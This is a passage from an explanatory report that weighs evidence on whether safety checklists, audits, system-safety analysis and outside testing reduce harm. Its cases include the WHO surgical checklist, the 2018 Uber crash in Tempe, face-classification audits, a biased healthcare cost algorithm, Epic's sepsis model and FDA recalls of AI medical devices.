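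### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides better data because hospitals count deaths. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and count the sponges. The team thus has to state its assumptions explicitly, and somebody has to confirm them.

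Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in one hospital in each of eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They compared patient outcomes before and after surgical teams began using it, and found that deaths fell by nearly half. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made the same before-and-after comparison across almost the whole province.

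| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, each with a local project leader | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Same-day surgery | About 10% of patients | About 61% of patients |

Chance could explain the small fall in Ontario's deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out anything close to a halving of deaths but not a modest benefit. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later patients.

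One explanation for the gap is that the WHO study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist over the same months, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements. Staff also knew that researchers were counting complications and may have taken more care. Haynes and colleagues found the same result whether or not an observer was in the room, but this only partly answers the objection, because staff knew about the study either way.

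The fall in complications at one hospital in a rich country, from 11.6% to 7.0%, is especially hard to explain, because its teams already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients and that share barely changed. The cause might be better teamwork or something unrelated to the checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach's team added that the claimed halving of deaths was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts. But neither study had a comparison group, so that weakness alone doesn't favour either result.

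Critics of the Ontario study blamed poor implementation. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Taylor, Leitch and colleagues pointed out in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that nobody audited these self-reported figures. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's hospital, where some surgeons needed repeated reminders to take the exercise seriously.

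In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the records of 45 operations at a Danish hospital with video from the operating room. Teams completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% on video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed silent checks. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, so they were unlikely to be at their most careless. The study covered one operating room, more than a decade after Ontario's rule, so it can't establish what happened in Ontario, but it does give reason to doubt a reported figure of 98%.

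Full use of the checklist seems to go with better results, but this evidence can be misleading. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole list in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients and did not fall for the others. But teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a completed checklist is partly a sign that the patient was already at low risk.

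Ontario's low starting risk explains less than it seems to. Taylor and colleagues worried that the many minor operations would hide a benefit in serious ones. But deaths fell by about 8% among patients who stayed in hospital and 9% among emergency patients, close to the 8% for all patients, and all of these changes could be due to chance. In the WHO study's four richer hospitals, deaths fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be due to chance. A fall of a third would have taken Ontario's death rate from 0.71% to about 0.47%, well below the interval of 0.60% to 0.70% around its actual result. Low risk may still have mattered in another way, since Canadian hospitals had long required several of the steps on the list.

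Leape also thought three months was too soon to see an effect. Urbach's team measured outcomes from the third to the sixth month after each hospital started, and longer periods gave similar results. In the WHO study, Haynes and colleagues began collecting results in the first week. If teams need a year to learn the checklist, that study's immediate success is harder to explain.

The WHO study probably overstated what the checklist could do in well-equipped hospitals, and Ontario's hospitals probably overstated how fully they used it. Nobody measured actual use across the province, so the two effects can't be separated. The studies' authors still disagreed years later, when Urbach and Dimick argued against Haynes and Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a debate in the medical journal BMJ.

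### Bad measures or badly used ones?

Defenders of the measures reply that such findings are evidence against vague or unenforced rules, not against checks in general. Many critics of AI auditing agree. The Living Library's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a digest of Goodman and Trehu's report, describes audits as a potentially "robust means" of holding AI systems accountable, if their design improves. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn that present methods can do harm and that a company's internal audits easily become "safety-washing", but they too want credible standards for outside audits.

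Scotland offers some support for this reply. Its health service introduced the surgical checklist with local champions in every hospital and continuing monitoring, according to Taylor and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Scottish government. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of the research, summarises a study of all Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, in which Ramsay and colleagues linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Death rates among patients who had no surgery did not improve in the same way, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, which may account for some of the fall. California's inspections are stronger evidence that a check backed by penalties can reduce harm.

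The reply can also become impossible to refute. If defenders credit the checklist for every success and blame its users for every failure, no result could show that it doesn't work. Urbach's team noticed that few of their critics had considered that possibility. The team called for trials that randomly assign whole hospitals, or that introduce a measure at different hospitals on different dates.

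A randomised trial could separate the two readings. A regulator would randomly assign organisations to have no new duty, to report their compliance, or to report it and also accept unannounced observation. Researchers would compare the records with what people did, and count the harm in each group. If reporting improved only the records, while observation changed the work and reduced harm, the defenders would be right that enforcement was missing. If people followed the measure faithfully and harm stayed the same, the measure itself would be ineffective. Power's theory would gain the most support if observation also improved the records without changing the work.

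The work may be easier to observe with AI than in surgery. The bank's computers could log how long an employee spends on each refusal and how often anyone reverses one. An auditor could soon tell from those logs whether employees were reviewing the refusals or just ticking boxes.

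## The case that failures come from the surrounding organisation

If the bank fires the employees who tick boxes without reading the files, their replacements will face the same pile of cases. Specialists in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies whole systems, think most accidents similarly come from the way software, people, managers and regulators interact, and can happen even when every component passes its tests.

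### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had been added, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

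The people who wrote the specification had not considered what would happen if an alarm came at that moment. The software did what the specification required, so it would have passed verification, and more reliable parts would not have helped.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events system accidents. His theory of "normal accidents", as Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, concerns systems with complex interaction, where small failures can combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, where steps follow each other with too little slack for people to intervene. Perrow argued that accidents are normal in systems with both features. AI often fits this description once an organisation builds it into its routines. If a benefits agency's software flags a family for fraud at night and another program stops the family's payments by morning, no official has had time to notice a mistake.

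Extra safeguards can make a system more complex. Leveson cites flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control system in case one failed. Every software problem in the tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

### Control passes down, feedback passes up

Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because she treats safety as a problem of control that organisations can solve. Her model, STAMP, starts from constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a reactor's pressure staying below a set maximum. Legislators and regulators constrain companies, managers constrain their staff, and operators or computers control the machinery. Rules and commands pass down this hierarchy, and measurements and reports pass back up. Everyone in it acts on their understanding of what is happening below them. Accidents occur when a constraint is missing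 or nobody enforces it, or when missing, wrong or late feedback makes that understanding inaccurate.

An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 shows how a safety assumption can go out of date. Leveson (2026) recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that everyone believed the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true. The composition of the catalyst later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, even after similar incidents at other Shell sites. The protective devices worked as designed but did not prevent the explosion.

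Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the model to AI. Whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate model of the process. Dobbe finds these badly lacking in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the effects of a false accusation in their model of the process, the need for a proper way to appeal would have been obvious. A more accurate classifier would have reduced the number of false accusations, but it would not have helped the families who were still wrongly accused.

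### The Tempe crash, level by level

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

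| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
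| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing this way. If the designers had written down "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" as an explicit assumption and shown it to the trainers, someone would probably have objected. An outside evaluator could also have found the problem by sending a dummy with a bicycle across a test track, but not by checking the software against its own specification.

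The braking system had a similar weakness. When an emergency called for very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the operator got no warning until it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the software was designed only to slow the car gradually, since full braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that a standard car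 would miss a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

Uber's design therefore depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before impact, whereas an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

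Monitoring had a good chance of preventing this crash. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, and about 23 minutes before the crash she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported an offence. Even so, through these reviews they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, fired nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

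Managers had made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second person had recorded unusual events and could also serve as a lookout. Uber's test division had no safety department. Its head of operations was responsible for both keeping the tests running and managing safety, and had no experience in safety management. Layered accountability would have required someone independent of the tests who had the power to stop them and a reason to look at the videos. Uber later set up a separate safety department.

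Arizona's government could have asked about all this before the tests began, but it required no application from companies that kept a person in the car. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit their own safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. The NTSB recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit after the crash, and all six companies that applied had to supply more information before they got one. This suggests that outside reviewers find gaps in safety plans, but the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether such reviews make roads safer.

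Each of the four measures could plausibly have saved the woman's life, but people make that judgement knowing how she died. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber had also limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so a clean record there would be little evidence of which changes had worked.

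### Does Leveson's method find more hazards?

Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems in advance. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, map who controls what, list control actions that could be dangerous, and work out what could cause each one. For Uber's car, the list might include "the software delays braking while the operator is looking away".

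Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison. Before the plant opened, a team had examined part of it with HAZOP, a standard chemical-industry method for identifying deviations such as a pipe with no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the control of a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team found the flaw, although it knew nothing about the fire and had only information from before the opening. It had fewer than half as many people and spent less than half as much time.

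| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 436 recommended actions | Leveson gives no total |
| Flaw behind the later fire | Missed | Found |

This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one plant, and Leveson has a stake in the result. HAZOP had already missed the flaw when the STPA team began, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP in finding it.

Other comparisons are mixed. Teikari, in a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, another established technique. But Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA gave similar results to failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component might fail and what would follow. They applied both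 methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system, the kind of technology that Uber had switched off in Tempe.

All of these studies are about finding faults, the second rung of the evidence ladder. A team that lists more hazards may prevent more accidents, but only if somebody acts on the list and the extra hazards are ones that hurt people.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A sceptic could object that the theory explains every accident once it has happened. No organisation has perfect feedback, so an investigator who looks for a gap after a crash will find one. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and many organisations with similar weaknesses never kill anyone. Leveson sometimes makes claims that are open to this objection. She writes of the 1984 Bhopal disaster that if a worker had not left out one safety part, something else would have set off an accident, which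 may be true but which nobody can check.

The theory also does not readily show which gap to close first. Leveson criticises investigators for choosing one "root cause" arbitrarily. In a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, a pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon when he should have typed "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations, from the pilots' haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation data. Including all seven gives a fuller account, but an airline that can afford to fix only two still has to choose which.

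A full analysis could also be expensive, because analysts have to cover managers and regulators as well as the machine, and revise their work whenever the system changes, as AI systems often do. Dobbe concedes that AI's flexibility makes it hard to build good models of the process. Leveson replies that other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once staff have experience with it, but she also calls for more research on cost.

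The best answer to the charge of hindsight is that people can check the theory's predictions about missing feedback before an accident. In January 2018 an analyst could have asked how Uber's supervisors knew that operators were watching the road. Since hardly anyone reviewed the videos, the theory predicts that distracted operators would go unnoticed. Watching a random sample of the videos would have tested this within days, and if nearly all the operators had been attentive, the prediction would have failed. A harder test would be to score many companies for missing feedback and compare how many people their systems harm for the same amount of use. Until someone does this, the theory is a good guide to where to look for problems, but there is little evidence about how much harm it prevents.

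### Agreement and conflict with the four measures

The system-safety view supports all four recommended measures, with conditions. Dobbe counts audits, accident investigations and reporting systems as feedback, and wants audits to cover every level of control, including the people a system affects. An audit of Uber's software alone would not have revealed that the videos went unwatched. Explicit assumptions matter too, but somebody has to check whether they still hold. Leveson suggests that a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have warned the company at Moerdijk. A model card filed at release can likewise become outdated if the developer later retrains the model.

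The clearest conflict is over punishment. Dobbe adopts Leveson's maxim that "Blame is the enemy of safety" and favours non-punitive audits, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations, although they could be fired for using a phone at the wheel. Yet California's inspectors could penalise employers, and injuries fell. The two positions are compatible if penalties fall on the organisation and staff can speak freely, which is roughly how US aviation works. Under similar rules in Arizona, an operator could have admitted that she struggled to watch the road for a whole shift, and Uber would have risked losing its permission to test if it had ignored her.

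## Do outside tests find faults that developers miss, and are the faults fixed?

An outsider who spent an afternoon with Uber's videos could have found a fault that its managers had missed. Researchers have run similar checks on AI products already on sale. Three are discussed here because later evidence shows some of what happened after the checks. One product classified faces, one chose patients for extra care and one warned hospitals of sepsis. All three had serious faults that their makers had either missed or not made public. It is harder to establish how well the makers fixed the faults, and harder still to tell whether the fixes reduced harm.

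### Companies named in public

Gender Shades, a 2017 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. It used photographs of parliamentarians, 46% of whom had darker skin. In other face collections of the time the share was as low as 5.4%, and a test on such a collection can easily hide a fault. For example, a product might misclassify 30% of darker-skinned people and 1% of everyone else. If darker-skinned people make up 5.4% of the test, the overall error rate is only about 2.6% (0.054 × 30% + 0.946 × 1%), and the developer would see no sign of the fault.

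The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. They divided people into four groups by sex and skin tone. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

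| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The audit therefore reached the second rung of the evidence ladder, and the repeat test reached the third by confirming at least a partial repair.

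It is less certain that the companies fixed their products because the audit named them. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they might have started out worse and improved just as much. The auditors also chose the original three companies partly for their market share, and large companies have more money and more reputation to protect, although Amazon is large too, which weakens that explanation. IBM released its new version in 66 days, which suggests that some of the work was already under way. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Kairos's founder had also responded to the audit publicly, yet the company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Knowing about the problem was not enough to make Kairos fix it, though a small company may have needed longer to collect better data.

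Amazon's later results strengthen the case for naming companies. *Actionable Auditing* published Amazon's poor result in January 2019. That October, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three products on photographs of 80 celebrities. In classifying gender, Amazon's gap in accuracy between men and women was now 0.5 percentage points and Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points. Amazon's results thus resembled those of the unnamed companies before an audit named it and those of the named companies afterwards. The comparison is rough, because photographs of celebrities may be easier to classify than those of parliamentarians.

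The repairs may have been narrow. When the same test had the software estimate people's ages, a task no public audit had covered, the gap between the best and worst groups was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the tasks on which they have been publicly tested. That fits the numbers, but estimating age is also harder. Amazon's estimates were within eight years of the truth only 58% of the time, which leaves more room for differences between groups, and no earlier test shows whether the gap used to be wider.

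IBM's update also shows why someone other than the developer should check a repair. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the classifications to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence. Both numbers are correct, but a customer who uses every classification would see an error rate closer to 16.97%.

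None of this shows whether harm fell, because nobody counted the mistakes that customers' applications made before and after the updates. Fewer errors on a test set may mean fewer insulting or damaging mistakes in use. The repair may also have harmed some people. To make its data more diverse, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr, and neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to this use. *Saving Face* adds that software which sorts everyone into male or female can hurt transgender people even when it works as designed. A company can avoid that problem only by withdrawing the feature. Twitter did roughly this with a biased tool for cropping pictures. According to Verma and colleagues, it acknowledged the fault and stopped using the tool for most image previews.

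### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Gender Shades required only the access an ordinary customer has. Such a test can measure an error rate but usually can't explain it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually complete data on a commercial product, including its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and what later happened to the patients.

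US hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing attention and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm met its own specification, which was to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, and it was using cost as a stand-in for need. At the score that brought automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, because Black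 patients received less care for the same illnesses. With the number of conditions held equal, their care cost $1,801 a year less, a difference that more accurate cost predictions would reproduce more closely.

This product would have passed verification but failed validation. The fault was that it was designed to predict cost, not that the developers had overlooked a bug. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and a Society of Actuaries comparison had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did it. Outsiders found the fault because they compared the product's scores with laboratory results and diagnoses.

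Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the fault by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the entry score with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm could not achieve this, because it has to predict illness, whereas the simulation used illnesses that the researchers could already see. When they trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the Black share of the top 3% was 14.1% for one that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the share but left it well below the simulated 46.5%.

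Doctors at the hospital also acted as a safeguard, because they could use their own judgement about whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, enrolling the same share of each band as the doctors did. Chance could explain the difference, so the doctors corrected little of the bias, if any.

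The researchers and the algorithm's maker then tested a change together. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from a score based on a single prediction, such as future cost, reduced the bias by 84%. This is good evidence that the algorithm could be repaired, but the test used data rather than patients. Showing that the change reduced harm would require knowing which hospitals installed a changed version, how many sicker patients then entered the programmes, and whether those patients stayed healthier as a result.

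### The sepsis model, followed through to a repair

The best recent evidence on whether faults are fixed concerns Epic's sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers found 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

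Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals enter to get paid, while the University of Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called a definition based on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical use. The team also excluded warnings that came after a clinician had intervened, since by then a warning is useless.

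A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after doctors had begun tests or treatment. With only data from before that point, it did no better than chance. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

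Other hospitals also found problems with the Epic sepsis model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alerts in two county emergency departments caught too few cases to be useful. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes how the model's performance varied across nine hospitals.

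Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals could train it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The hospitals acted on the new version's alerts while the old version ran silently.

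| Who tested | Version 1, area under the curve | Version 2, area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | Not yet released |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The new version did better at every site, and this time the outside researchers' results broadly agreed with Epic's own. It also performed well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms fell but remained common. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. That is roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one, down from six to 13.

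These figures count each patient once, which makes the model look better. It produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it has hundreds of chances to be right about a patient who stays for a week. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once, but only 0.62 when each prediction is counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the second measure is closer to their experience. Wong, Currey and colleagues similarly calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

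Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, to improve the software. That makes it hard to credit the study with starting the work, though it may have influenced the result, since the new version dropped the definition of sepsis that the Michigan team had criticised. Epic's explanation was that the Sepsis-3 definition did not exist when it developed the first model. But Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016 and Epic released that model in 2018, so the company had time to test the model against Sepsis-3 before hospitals began to rely on it.

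A repaired product also has to reach its users. In August 2025, three years after the new version's release, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version, so their patients were still exposed to the fault that outsiders had found. It is also not known how much patients gained from the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and a more accurate alert saves a life only if it reaches staff who don't already suspect sepsis, have time to respond and believe it.

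### Recalls of AI medical devices

Three famous products may not be typical, so it helps to look at a whole industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Nearly all the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it on patients first.

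Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that a recall is any removal or correction of a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces, and that companies start almost all recalls voluntarily. A recalled device may therefore stay in use. Of 162 recalls of AI devices, 42% were due to software design, and the company was still investigating the cause of another 23%. A recall therefore shows that someone found a fault and that a repair has at least begun.

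*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices, affecting 60 of the devices. More than half of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Companies issued 43% of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that testing before sale missed faults that soon became obvious in use.

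When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An unresolved recall could mean that hospitals are still using faulty devices, or only that the regulator has not closed the file, and the study doesn't show which.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether companies had reported testing the devices on clinical data. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. When recalls are rare, as they are here, an odds ratio of 2.8 means somewhat less than 2.8 times the risk. For example, if companies recalled four of every 100 devices with reported validation, they would recall about ten of every 100 without it.

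*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw numbers for 903 devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Company stated there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

From these figures, the odds of a recall were about 3.2 times as high without a study as with one. But the association was much weaker after the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices. They estimated a hazard ratio, which compares recall rates among devices not yet recalled and so allows for some devices having been on sale longer than others. For devices with no information about a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning a recall rate 39% higher than for devices with a reported study. The 95% interval runs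 from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe this as an increased risk, because they had decided to use that label whenever their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. That threshold allows up to a one in five chance that there is no increase. The model's estimates for devices known to have no study are just as uncertain. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlap almost entirely.

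Part of the raw difference may come from the kind of device. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. If hardware makers report fewer clinical studies, the lack of a study would look more dangerous than it is. The adjustment could also have gone too far, because the model accounts for whether users or manufacturers had reported problems with the device. If poor testing lets through a fault that leads to complaints and then a recall, comparing only devices with similar complaints would hide some of the harm that poor testing did. With just 43 recalled devices and more than 30 characteristics to consider, the data are too sparse to show how much each of these problems matters.

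The second result does not independently confirm the first, since both teams started from the FDA's list, at dates about three months apart. Neither result shows that validation prevents recalls, because companies that pay for clinical studies, like those that volunteer for audits, may be more careful than others.

More recalls can also mean that people are monitoring devices more closely. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also have more devices in use and larger departments looking for faults. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled eight of the 16 devices with problem reports in both of the databases searched, but only 22 of the 826 with none. The eight may have been worse devices,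 or people may have been watching them more closely. This uncertainty affects all evidence from adverse-event reports.

These studies also don't isolate the effect of outside testing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, compiled the data that Ren and colleagues used. They recorded whether the FDA's online summary reported a clinical study, but not who carried it out. Of the 505 devices with a reported study, 259 had no stated study design and only 12 had a randomised trial. The recalls therefore suggest, at most, that devices with a reported clinical study do better than devices without one.

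### Why some faults get fixed

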